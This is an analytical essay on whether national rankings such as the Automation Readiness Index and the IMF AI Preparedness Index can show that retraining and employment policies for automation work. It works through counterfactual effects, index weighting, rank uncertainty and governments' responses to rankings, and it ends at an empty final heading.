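# Can cross-country benchmarks show whether national policies for automation transition work?

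## The policies, the benchmarks and what it means for a policy to work

When machines or software take over part of a job, the person who did it may need new skills, a new employer or a different occupation. Most rich countries run public programmes to help with this. International bodies, consultancies and academics compare how well countries do this and publish the results as scores, tables and rankings. A country may rank near the top because its policy helps workers, or because it has a strong economy, a large budget or a well-written strategy document, and readers can rarely tell which from the ranking alone.

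Economists classify most of these programmes as active labour-market policy, meaning public programmes that help people into work rather than pay them benefits. Such programmes chiefly offer training, job-search help, hiring subsidies and public jobs. Plans for automation rely mainly on vocational training, targeted retraining and public employment services.

### Who pays, who takes part and what the worker gets

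Vocational training teaches the skills of a particular occupation, mostly to people in their teens and early twenties. The state usually pays for the schools. In a dual system, which combines school with a paid apprenticeship in a firm, the employer pays the apprentice's wage and the cost of training at work. The benefit against automation is mostly preventive, because young people start out with skills that employers still want and, if the course was broad enough, a base for learning the next set. It does little for older workers, such as a 50-year-old claims clerk. Most of the money comes from education budgets, so the usual counts of labour-market spending leave it out.

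Targeted retraining prepares workers who have lost, or may lose, their jobs for a different occupation. The typical trainee is a displaced worker, someone who lost a stable job because the employer closed or cut staff. Taxes or an unemployment insurance fund usually cover the course, and often a living allowance, but trainees go months without a wage and have little time to look for a job. If software now does a claims clerk's work, for example, retraining is meant to prepare the clerk to become a payroll officer or an electrician, at a wage not too far below the old one.

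A public employment service is the state agency that registers jobseekers, matches them to vacancies and sends them to programmes. General taxes or contributions from workers and employers pay for it. Most of its users are unemployed people, many of whom register because they must do so to receive benefits. The service might shorten the clerk's search or tell them about a vacancy in an occupation they had not considered. Its caseworkers often also decide who gets a retraining place, and the people they pick are not a random sample of the unemployed.

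### Four things a benchmark can measure

A benchmark is any measure that compares countries or agencies with one another or with a standard. Benchmarks of labour-market policy differ most in which stage of a policy they measure, from the law itself to what happens to workers.

The easiest thing to measure is whether a policy exists. An analyst reads the laws and strategy papers and assigns a score. The Automation Readiness Index, which the Economist Intelligence Unit compiled for 25 countries in 2018, works largely this way. If a score reflects only whether a policy exists, a retraining scheme with 200 places gets the same score as one with 200,000.

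Spending is another benchmark. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of what governments spend on labour-market programmes, which analysts usually express as a share of national income. Spending is better evidence of effort than a strategy paper, but it doesn't measure what happened to the people who took part in the programmes.

Outcomes are closer to what a worker cares about. An outcome is what happened to the people served, such as the share in work a year later. The European Union's public employment services compare such results in a scheme called benchlearning. But the employment rate among former jobseekers depends on the local economy and the kind of people the agency served, as well as on the agency's work.

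The effect of a policy is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without it. The evidence on effects comes mostly from evaluations of single programmes, which researchers carried out in different years and by different methods. Nobody can collect effects by sending ministries a questionnaire, so the most important measure is also the hardest to obtain for thirty countries at once.

### The missing half of the comparison

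Take one trainee and look a year ahead. Write Y₁ for her outcome if she takes the course (1 if she is in work, 0 if not) and Y₀ for her outcome if she does not. The programme effect for her is Y₁ − Y₀. Only one of the two ever happens, so no register or survey, however good, contains the other. Researchers therefore work with averages:

programme effect = share of participants in work − share of the same participants who would have been in work without the programme

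An invented example shows how much depends on the second term. Countries A and B each run a retraining course that costs €5,000 a place.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining programme exists | yes | yes |
| Spending per trainee | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Trainees in work after a year | 70% | 45% |
| Trainees who would have been in work anyway | 68% | 37% |
| Programme effect | 2 points | 8 points |
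| Extra people in work per 1,000 trainees | 20 | 80 |
| Cost per extra person in work | €250,000 | €62,500 |

The two countries tie on existence and spending, and A leads by 25 points on outcomes. Those scores might lead a minister from B to look to A for lessons, although B's course puts four times as many extra people into work for the same money. Most of A's trainees would have found jobs without the course, perhaps because unemployment there is low or because caseworkers pick the likeliest candidates. B had more room to improve, since 63% of its trainees would have been out of work without the course, against 32% in A. But B's course also helps a larger share of those people, about 13% compared with about 6% in A.

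The 68% and the 37% are hard to estimate because nobody observes them. Comparing trainees with jobseekers who did not train can mislead. Suppose half of B's non-trainees are in work after a year. Trainees, at 45%, then look 5 points worse off, and the course looks harmful. That difference combines the true effect of 8 points with a gap of −13 points (37 minus 50) that existed from the start, because B's caseworkers sent the people with the poorest prospects. Where the most motivated jobseekers sign up instead, the same comparison makes the course look better than it is.

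A randomised trial removes that gap by lottery. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places and chance decides who gets one, winners and losers are alike on average, in motivation and health as well as in age and schooling. The losers' employment rate then estimates what the winners' rate would have been without a place. In practice, some winners never turn up, and some losers find a similar course elsewhere. If 70% of winners and 20% of losers train, and the winners' employment rate ends up 4 points higher, those 4 points are the effect of the offer. Winning made the difference between training and not training for only half of the applicants (70% minus 20%), so the effect of training on that half is 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8 points, provided the offer changed nothing else in their lives.

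Governments often refuse to allocate training places by lottery, so researchers have to build a comparison group. They may match each trainee with an untrained jobseeker of the same age, education, region, past earnings and time out of work. This works if nothing else affects both who trains and who finds a job, but motivation may well affect both. They may instead compare the change in employment where a programme opened with the change where it did not, assuming that employment in the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Or they may use a rule, such as an age limit of 25, and compare people just on either side of it, which estimates the effect only for people near the limit. The data can make these assumptions more or less believable but cannot prove them.

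Effects are also harder to measure precisely than outcomes. Suppose A and B each run a trial with 1,000 trainees and 1,000 controls. The margin of error on the 25-point gap in outcomes is about 4 points, so A clearly leads on outcomes. The margin on the 6-point gap in effects is about 6 points, because it combines the errors in four employment rates instead of two. The true gap in effects could be close to zero or as large as 12 points. Samples large enough to rank outcomes with confidence can therefore be barely large enough to rank effects, which may partly explain why agencies publish outcomes.

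### Why the question is pressing, and why the shock differs

Governments have to choose programmes before they know how large the problem is. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest. Researchers do have early findings on young workers, but these differ from country to country.

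The most worrying findings come from the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations, those whose tasks AI can most readily do or assist with, was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other, which together produce the 19% gap. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

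Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the estimates are larger than those from national surveys. Remote work is a rival explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking economies and found that the AI effect on junior hiring largely disappears once they separate it from that of working from home, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, so the dispute is unresolved.

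The change in France is in the same direction but takes a different form. The Banque de France study *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to figures quoted in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). However, contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that report intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

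CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had led to substantial decreases in hiring or increases in job separations. Youth hiring weakened more in jobs with low exposure to AI. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in those jobs, and from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs more vulnerable to AI substitution. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as competing causes. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployment risk in exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed workers have had more trouble finding jobs, though that period includes the whole pandemic.

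Some of this difference between countries is probably real, but the three studies measure different things. The American figure is a stock of employed people aged 22 to 25, the French one is a flow of permanent contracts at ages 21 to 29, and the Canadian one is a hiring rate at ages 15 to 29. Only a study that applied the same definitions, sample rules and statistical method to every country's data could separate differences in the shock from differences in measurement. This problem also affects benchmarks of policies. If young people's prospects in exposed jobs have worsened more in one country than in another, identical programmes will produce different outcomes, and the country with the milder shock will seem to have the better programme.

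Where researchers see damage, it is mainly in hiring rather than layoffs, and this affects which policies could help. A retraining scheme for people who have lost stable jobs may not admit a 23-year-old who never got a first job. She is more likely to use the public employment service or to need a different kind of training. Wyonch (2026), writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, wants more industry- and job-specific training for early-career workers, beyond the work placements that colleges and universities already arrange. The American data give that proposal some support. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. Finding out whether a training programme can supply such experience early, and raise employment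 by doing so, would require measuring the programme's effects.

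## How automation-readiness indices score labour-market policy

*The Automation Readiness Index* (2018) ranks 25 countries, most of them members of the G20 group of large economies, on how ready their governments were for automation. ABB, an engineering company that makes industrial robots, commissioned it from the Economist Intelligence Unit in 2017. South Korea came first with 91.3 points out of 100 and Indonesia last with 33.1. It is a composite index, meaning that each country's score is a weighted average of many rescaled indicators. The report includes the definitions and weights, so readers can see how much a retraining scheme contributes to a country's score.

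### From grades to scores

The compilers used 52 items in three categories: innovation, education and labour-market policy. For seven items, such as national spending on research, they took figures from UNESCO, the World Bank and similar bodies. They graded the other 45 themselves from 0 to 2, using public documents and more than 80 interviews with local experts. All seven items with outside figures are in the innovation category, so the labour-market score consists entirely of the compilers' own grades.

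They then stretched every item to run from 0 to 100:

rescaled score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

The index rescales each item from 0 to 100, where 0 is the lowest value among the 25 countries and 100 is the highest. If the grades for an item run from 0 to 2, a grade of 1 becomes 50. If the weakest country already had a 1, that 1 would become 0, and moving from 1 to 2 would add 100 points instead of 50. A country's score can therefore change because of what another government does, even if the country's own policy stays the same.

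The Economist Intelligence Unit's index gives innovation and education 40% of the total score each, and labour-market policy 20%. The Unit says it chose these weights because it focuses on the economy's long-term competitiveness. That aim is defensible, but a displaced worker would choose a different one.

### What earns marks

The labour-market category has eight indicators, each worth 12.5% of it. Four consist of a single item and four divide into two.

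| Indicator | What the compilers looked for | Category points per grade |
|---|---|---|
| Research and policymaking | A national review or strategy on automation; a forum where government and business discuss it | 3.125 for each item |
| Vocational training | A national dual system; a body that researches and develops vocational training | 3.125 for each item |
| Transition from university | National traineeship or internship programmes for graduates | 6.25 |
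| Targeted retraining | Programmes that retrain displaced workers for sectors in high demand | 6.25 |
| Workplace transitions | Programmes that support training or redeployment in private firms, especially small ones | 6.25 |
| Public employment services | A comprehensive employment service; a tool that shows the public which occupations are growing | 3.125 for each item |
| Sector linkages | Cooperation between the employment service and industry; a platform linking universities and industry | 3.125 for each item |
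| Regulations | A national review of new forms of employment | 6.25 |

Ten of the twelve definitions begin with "Existence of". The other two, both under sector linkages, concern cooperation and don't measure results either. The scale from 0 to 2 allows a middle grade for a partial policy, but the published definitions set no minimum number of trainees and no standard for what should happen to them after training.

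A government can earn some of the points without running a programme. It could collect a quarter of the category's total without training anyone, by reviewing automation, setting up a forum to discuss it and reviewing new forms of employment. The review of new forms of employment carries as much weight as all of targeted retraining.

For policies run by regions or cities, as in federal countries, the compilers assessed the country's most affluent city or metropolitan area to capture the most advanced practice. They acknowledge that the result may not represent the whole country. Canada, for example, owes its fifth place partly to school reforms in provinces such as Ontario. If a country's poorer regions also face the greatest risk from automation, its score reflects policy in the place that needs it least.

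### One grade

For an undivided indicator such as retraining, with grades that run from 0 to 2, the arithmetic is short:

one grade = 50 × 12.5% = 6.25 points in the labour-market category

6.25 × 20% = 1.25 points in the overall index

Germany, Singapore and South Korea share the lead on labour-market policy with 93.8 points (93.75 before rounding), and Japan is fourth with 87.5. The gap is 6.25 points, which is as much as a country would lose if a single analyst gave it a 1 instead of a 2 for graduate internships. The joint leaders are each the equivalent of one such grade short of a perfect score, and Japan is two short. The published results fit this arithmetic, since every labour-market score is a multiple of 3.125 before rounding. China, Estonia and the United States tie at 68.8, but they could have lost their marks on different items.

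Targeted retraining counts for 2.5% of the overall index (12.5% of 20%), so a country with no retraining for displaced workers would gain 2.5 points out of 100 if it introduced a scheme that earned top marks. A national campaign on the safe use of data, a separate indicator in the innovation category, is worth 4 points. Retraining, vocational training and the employment service together make up 7.5% of the index. Adult training also appears under education, where a lifelong-learning strategy and funding for it account for another 4.4%.

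The Economist Intelligence Unit warns that its grades show that a government has acted in a particular direction, and that a grade "cannot be interpreted as a measure of effectiveness" or of how well officials run the programme. The experts it interviewed were often less impressed than the scores suggest. Elizabeth Fordham of the OECD saw pockets of success in vocational training in Germany and other European countries, but also a "long tail" of schools that prepare large numbers of people for low-skill jobs. Singapore scored well on lifelong learning after it gave every citizen aged 25 or over a training credit of S$500. The scheme was less than two years old when the compilers did their research, and they expected it would take several more years to get a clear picture of its usefulness.

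### Asking executives instead

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* instead uses data that other institutions had already collected, and covers 174 countries as of 2023. Its four dimensions are digital infrastructure; skills and labour-market policy; innovation and openness to trade; and the legal framework. The IMF rescales each item by the same lowest-to-highest method, but on a scale from 0 to 1. It then takes a simple average of the items within each dimension and a simple average of the four dimensions.

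Active labour-market policy is one item out of eleven in the second dimension:

1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, or about 2.3% of the index

A country that moved from the worst rating in the world to the best on the labour-policy item would gain 0.023 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. That is about the gap between Singapore, which scores 0.80, and Denmark, which scores 0.78, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. The number of fixed telephone lines counts for slightly more, because digital infrastructure makes up a quarter of the total score and has only ten items.

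These weights apply when the data are complete. Since December 2024 the IMF has withheld a dimension's score if fewer than a quarter of its variables are available. A score therefore requires only three of the eleven variables, and active labour-market policy need not be among them.

The item measures the opinions of business executives, whom the World Economic Forum, the organiser of the Davos meetings, surveyed for its competitiveness rankings. According to *The Global Competitiveness Report 2019* (2019), the Forum asked them to what extent "labour market policies help unemployed people to reskill and find new employment", with skills matching and retraining as examples. Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a great extent), and a country's score was the average.

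In the 2019 round, the forum kept 12,987 survey responses. The median economy had 87, Gabon had 33 and India had 309. The forum's partners in each country had to list firms that reflected the economy's sectors, with at least a third of them large and at least a third small, and then pick firms at random. Jobseekers and trainees were not surveyed. Large firms may still dominate the responses. Vera and Rendon (2023), in *Is the Global Competitiveness Index by the World Economic Forum a reliable tool…?*, studied Latin American countries and concluded that the forum's index rests largely on the opinions of large firms.

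This question is in one respect better than anything in the Automation Readiness Index, because it is about whether policies help. Executives, however, cannot know the answer. A manager may notice whether retrained applicants turn up and how well they do the job, but cannot see whether the same people would have found work without the course. The World Economic Forum argues that business leaders are probably the best judges of the environment they operate in. That is persuasive for the ease of finding skilled staff, but less so for what happens to people who have no contact with their firms.

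Swissinfo reported that Switzerland ranked first on this question in 2019, and also ranked first for linking pay to productivity. Swiss programmes may be unusually good, or executives in a prosperous country may think well of most of its institutions, and their answers would be the same in either case.

The index describes preparedness as of 2023, but the IMF used the latest year available for each item, and the series it links to for active labour-market policy runs from 2017 to 2019. The forum's 2019 scores were weighted averages of the 2018 and 2019 rounds. The "2023" measure of retraining and job matching therefore most likely consists of executives' opinions from before the pandemic and more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. In 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, still used the index, plotting it against the share of employment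 in occupations highly exposed to AI.

Four of the five labour-market items in the IMF's index come from the same survey of executives, and one of them conflicts with the purpose of the others. Countries score highest on it if each company sets its own wages and lowest if bargaining is centralised. The IMF concedes in its notes that centralised bargaining could help promote the retraining of workers in their current jobs, so a country could lose points for an institution that helps its workers adapt.

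The IMF advises that the index should serve as a guide to areas for improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes", because several items measure perceptions. It adds that nobody is yet certain what institutions an economy needs in order to adopt AI widely. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, nevertheless reported that the index ranked India 72nd.

### The case for scoring readiness

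Those who built these indices never promised to estimate programme effects, so it would be unfair to judge the indices on that basis. Lennon, who led ABB's index project, describes its aims in *Is any country ready for an automated world?* Stories about automation were mostly fearful at the time, and ABB hoped that a ranking with a credible method would start an informed discussion about the role of government. The Washington Post and other outlets covered the ranking. ABB planned to repeat the exercise every year to help governments find and pursue better policies.

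There was also little else to measure, because in 2017 the wave of automation that the compilers had in mind had barely reached the labour market, and no evaluation could have tested a policy against it. The Economist Intelligence Unit said its comparison examined countries' starting points, on topics for which few or no comparable data existed. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University whom it interviewed, thought it would take a couple of decades to find out which policies work, but governments have to decide sooner than that whether they need an employment service.

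Low grades can be informative. If a country scores 0 because a careful analyst found no retraining for displaced workers anywhere in it, then no such programme is helping them. High grades are much weaker evidence, because a country can score 2 whether its scheme helps thousands of people or nobody. The absence of a programme is a loss only if the programme would have worked, however, and a country that chose not to copy an ineffective one has saved money.

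So the defence holds for an index used as a checklist, but not for one used to judge whether a government's policies work or to choose the top-ranked country as a model. Those uses require a comparison with what would have happened without the policies, which neither the grades nor the executives' opinions contain.

### Newer indices

Several indices published in 2025 and 2026 improve on the earlier data, though they are not designed to measure the effects of policies. The consultancy Whiteshield (2025) describes its Global Labour Resilience Index as a set of indicators of labour markets' readiness for AI-driven change. It also recommends active labour-market policies and accessible retraining, but its recommendations are not evidence that these policies work.

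The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* looks more broadly at the conditions that firms face in 101 economies, with labour as one of its ten topics. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the bank assesses regulation and public services through questionnaires to specialists, and a third part, how efficiently things work in practice, through surveys of firms. This is better than reading laws alone, but a survey of firms cannot show whether a jobseeker found work because of a course. eTrade for all, an international partnership on digital trade, names Georgia among the best performers on labour and credits its strong labour regulations.

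The ITUC, the international confederation of trade unions, objects to the labour topic on other grounds. It argues that the scoring puts too much weight on cutting costs and reducing worker protections, and it opposes any ranking of countries on labour. It cites a review panel that the World Bank commissioned in 2020 to examine Doing Business, the predecessor of Business Ready. The panel wanted the bank to restore and improve its indicator on employing workers but not to rank countries by it. The ITUC and the bank disagree about what good labour policy is, and better data would not settle that.

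The IMF's recent work goes furthest. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, built two indices around "new skills", meaning skills such as cloud computing that employers rarely or never asked for a decade or so ago. Their Skill Readiness Index, for which the IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) gives a coverage of 23 countries, averages four components with equal weight:

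- recent graduates likely to have new IT skills
- recent graduates likely to have other new skills
- adults' test scores in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving
- the share of adults who took part in job-related learning

Ireland, Finland and Denmark lead, while Chile, Italy and Hungary are near the bottom.

Adult learning counts for 25% here, roughly eleven times the weight of active labour-market policy in the AI Preparedness Index, and the data come from a survey of adults instead of executives. Participation is also better evidence than the existence of a scheme, because a scheme that nobody joins adds nothing to the score. But someone who attends a short course at work counts the same as someone who retrains for a new occupation, whether or not the training helped them.

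For the two graduate components, Jaumotte and colleagues make a larger assumption, that graduates in a given field have new skills in the same proportion in every country. They need it because they know how many people graduate in each field in each country but observe new skills only in American workers' online profiles. If Polish engineering courses taught twice as many new skills as American ones, Poland's score would not change.

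Their second measure, the Skill Imbalance Index, compares a country's likely demand for new skills with its likely supply, both relative to the United States. They estimate demand from the country's mix of occupations and the skills American employers seek in each. They recommend more training for workers where demand is high relative to supply, as in Sweden and the Netherlands. Where supply is ahead, as in Ireland and Poland, they want governments to help firms use the skills. The index can locate a possible shortage, but it doesn't show whether public training would fill it.

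The same paper also contains some evidence, separate from the indices, on how retraining might matter. Jaumotte and colleagues compared 96 German local labour markets between 2019 and 2023. Where few workers had been in retraining or apprenticeships in 2011–14, a rise in vacancies that asked for new skills reduced employment. The employment effect was better in places with more retraining, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would not have shown that retraining was responsible, because regions that retrain more workers may also have stronger firms or better schools. Jaumotte and colleagues did a similar analysis of American areas, comparing them by union membership, schooling and other local conditions, and state that they did not estimate the causal effects of policies.

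## How firm a country's rank is, and what governments do with it

In the Automation Readiness Index, Italy is 11th and China 12th, 0.4 points apart out of 100. France, in seventh place, is 5.8 points ahead of the United Kingdom in eighth, but the ranking shows both gaps as one place. A single labour-market grade is worth 1.25 points of the overall score, and four of the eleven gaps between neighbours in the top twelve are smaller than that. A different grade on one policy could have put Canada above Japan, or France above Estonia.

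### What the weights decide

At the published weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, a country needs two extra points on labour policy to make up for one lost on innovation. Someone who cares mainly about displaced workers might want a different rate of exchange. The ranking under other weights follows from two published numbers, a country's overall score T and its labour-market score L. Because innovation and education count equally, their average is

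average of the other two categories = (T − 0.2L) ÷ 0.8

For Italy that is (67.5 − 0.2 × 65.6) ÷ 0.8, or 68.0. For China it is (67.1 − 0.2 × 68.8) ÷ 0.8, or 66.7. If labour policy then gets a weight of w, and the other two categories share the rest equally, the new score is

new score = w × L + (1 − w) × average of the other two categories

With three equal weights, China scores 67.4 and Italy 67.2, so they swap places even though neither government has changed its policies. The table shows how four countries fare as labour policy is given more weight, with their ranks among the 25 in brackets.

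| Weight of labour policy | France | United Kingdom | Italy | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.8 (4th) | 73.4 (8th) | 68.0 (11th) | 66.7 (12th) |
| 20% (published) | 78.9 (7th) | 73.1 (8th) | 67.5 (11th) | 67.1 (12th) |
| 33% | 75.7 (7th) | 72.9 (8th) | 67.2 (12th) | 67.4 (11th) |
| 50% | 71.6 (8th) | 72.6 (7th) | 66.8 (12th) | 67.7 (11th) |
| 100% | 59.4 (12th) | 71.9 (6th) | 65.6 (joint 10th) | 68.8 (joint 7th) |

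Some ranks are much firmer than others. The United Kingdom leads France by 12.5 points on labour policy but trails by 10.4 on the other two categories, so it draws level only when labour policy's weight, w, is about 45% (w × 12.5 = (1 − w) × 10.4). Few people would give labour policy that much weight in an index of readiness for automation, although it might well be appropriate in an index of help for displaced workers. South Korea, Germany and Singapore fill the top three places at every weight in the table and tie for first when only labour policy counts.

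France could rank anywhere from fourth to twelfth, depending on the weights chosen. More data would not narrow that range, because the right weights depend on what the reader wants the index for. An honest report of France's position gives the range and the weights that produce each end of it.

### The places a country could hold

When scores come from samples, chance also makes ranks uncertain. The best-known case is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Each country tests a sample of at least 5,000 students, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different average. Statisticians have long calculated margins of error for these averages. Calculating one for a rank is harder, because a country's rank depends on other countries' scores as well as its own.

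Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, do it by comparing places in pairs. They explain the method with five American local areas, ranked by how well children from poorer families do as adults:

| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Rank | Ranks it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
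| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Take Trenton. Its estimate is far below Linton's and far above Albany's, by about ten standard errors in each case, so Linton must rank above it and Albany below. The differences from Gordon and Jordan are small enough to be chance. One area is therefore certainly better and one certainly worse, at the 95% level of confidence, and Trenton could be second, third or fourth. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, a paper on software that does these calculations, give the general rule:

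best possible rank = 1 + number of places that are clearly better

worst possible rank = total number of places − number that are clearly worse

Working out the range of ranks a country could hold requires a stricter standard than usual for calling one score clearly higher than another. In the 2018 reading test, Estonia came first among the OECD countries with 523 points and South Korea fifth with 514. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which would normally be enough to call Estonia better. But finding Korea's range takes 35 such comparisons, and with that many, a few large differences will turn up by luck. Once Mogstad and colleagues allow for this, Korea could be anywhere from 1st to 11th and Estonia from 1st to 5th, and six countries could be first.

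Ranks in the middle of the table are much less certain. Chetverikov and colleagues find that the United Kingdom, 13th in mathematics, could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd out of 37. Germany could be anywhere from 7th to 24th, and twelve countries could belong in the top five. Colombia is almost certainly last in mathematics. Mogstad and colleagues themselves regard the PISA results as fairly robust, and they are right about which countries do best and worst. But some governments have set targets for their place in the PISA tables, and a country like the United Kingdom that aimed for the top ten could hit or miss its target depending on which pupils happened to sit the test.

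Ranking countries by what their policies achieve would be more useful than ranking them by outcomes, but the ranks may be so imprecise that few of them mean much. The same paper shows the problem with mobility figures for American areas. These figures are outcomes, and because families choose where to live, a good figure may reflect the families more than the place. Economists get closer to the effect of the place by studying children who moved. Mogstad and colleagues simulated rankings of 50 areas, with settings based on the real data. An area's range of ranks covered about 6% of the possible ranks on average when they used the plain outcomes, but more than 70% when they used the estimates from movers. With samples ten times as large, the range based on movers would still have covered around 15%.

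The Automation Readiness Index has no margins of this kind because its labour-market scores are analysts' judgements, not averages from a sample, but this doesn't make its ranks more certain. If two teams graded the same policies independently, comparing their scores would give some idea of how much the judgements vary. A pairwise method could then use the disagreement to estimate a range for each country's rank.

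### Allowing for a country's circumstances

Even a precise rank may mostly reflect how rich or advanced a country already was. Context adjustment means correcting a performance measure for conditions that the body being judged does not control. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, tries this with the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. He compares each country's score with the score he would expect from its economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are:

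predicted preparedness = a + b × economic complexity

gap = actual preparedness − predicted preparedness

Complexity, measured from what a country exports and publishes, accounts for 79% of the variation in the IMF's preparedness index across 125 countries. Mandon identifies 24 "overperformers", which score higher than their complexity predicts and also reach a minimum score. The minimum is 0.7 for high-income countries and lower for the others.

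The adjustment considerably changes how countries compare. Singapore scores 0.80 against a prediction of 0.66. The United States has one of the highest scores in the world, 0.77, but falls below the 0.80 predicted for it as the most complex economy in the sample. Rwanda scores only 0.44 but exceeds its prediction of 0.39. The raw ranking would not show that a minister in a poor country probably has more to learn from Rwanda than from Switzerland.

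Mandon goes further in *AI readiness is a policy choice*, a World Bank blog post about the study, writing that such gaps "reveal the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". The gaps may reflect policy, but the method cannot show that they do. A fitted line runs through the middle of the data, so some countries will be above it even if no government has ever influenced its own score. The gap also includes the effects of whatever the equation leaves out, including wealth, history and errors in the data.

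Kazakhstan, for example, has the largest gap of the 24 overperformers, with a score of 0.55 against a prediction of 0.39. Mandon points to its plans for AI education and retraining, but he notes that its exports are mostly oil, gas and minerals, which count as simple products and lower its prediction. An oil exporter can pay for good broadband without producing complex goods. Oman, another oil exporter, exceeds its prediction by more than Denmark does, but it misses the list because its score is below 0.7.

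A country's history also matters. When Mandon tested 67 possible predictors of preparedness, one of the most reliable was life expectancy in 1960, which no current minister could have influenced.

The gap between a country's actual and predicted scores also depends on the comparison group. Mandon fits separate lines for different income groups, so Ghana and Oman get different predictions even though they have the same complexity score. Ghana scores 0.425, which is 0.031 above its own prediction of 0.394 but only 0.001 above Oman's prediction of 0.424.

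Mandon's prediction is the usual score of countries with similar economies. Those countries have policies of their own, so the prediction doesn't show what a country would have scored without its policies. If every government ran an equally good retraining programme, retraining would create no gap between any country's actual and predicted scores, however many people it helped. The adjustment can also hide success. If a government's schools and training made its economy more sophisticated, its predicted score would rise and it would get less credit.

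Active labour-market policy also makes up only about 2% of the score, so a country could rise well above its predicted score through better internet access and new data-protection laws, even if its retraining programme had no effect.

The World Bank post gives better advice elsewhere, telling governments to look at countries in a similar position but not to simply copy what they find there. Governments can reasonably use gaps to choose which countries to study, but they still have to do the study.

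### What a ranking can make governments do

Governments care about ranks even when the ranks are uncertain, and the best evidence comes from the World Bank's ranking of business regulation. Its annual Doing Business report scored the rules that small and medium-sized firms faced, such as the steps, time and fees required to start a company. The report covered 190 countries when the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* assessed it. Bank staff, who said in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", chose to publish a single rank because politicians and journalists would understand it.

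*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) presents evidence that governments respond to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Some leaders announced targets: Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th. More than 50 governments set up or designated committees that used the ranking's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places, while the others fell 13.

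Governments that set up a committee also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places against 0.55 for those without one, which suggests that they picked reforms that would improve their rank. But these governments may already have been keener on reform. Doshi and colleagues did not know when each committee started, so they could not compare the same country before and after.

A better test is whether reform sped up when the bank began to rank every country in 2006. Doshi and colleagues looked at four barriers to starting a business in 134 countries: the number of procedures, the days they took, the cost and the minimum capital. All four fell faster after 2006. Once they allowed for the existing downward trend, only procedures and cost still showed a break, of roughly 2% and 5%, and both were only marginally significant.

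The test was hard to pass because the bank had published the data on its website since 2002 and had named the best and worst performers in 2005. Governments had therefore already felt some pressure before the full ranking appeared, and an effect spread over those years would not show up as a sharp break. This means nobody can say how much the rank added to the effect of publishing the data.

To see why governments might care about their rank, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy (India). One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank. Those told 130th were about one point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to recommend investing there than either of the other groups. Those told 30th were no more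 willing than those given no rank.

So a bad rank may deter investors more than a good one attracts them. But real investors know far more than the four facts given in the experiment, and it tested a difference of 100 places, so it gives no reason to think that moving from 60th to 55th would attract investment.

Rankings can prompt reform in other fields too. Mogstad and colleagues recount how Germany's poor showing in the first PISA test set off a national argument about schools and eventually led to wide-ranging changes. This is the strongest argument for ranking countries on employment policy. Few voters follow what happens to displaced workers, but a low rank might embarrass a minister into paying attention.

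### Better scores without better policy

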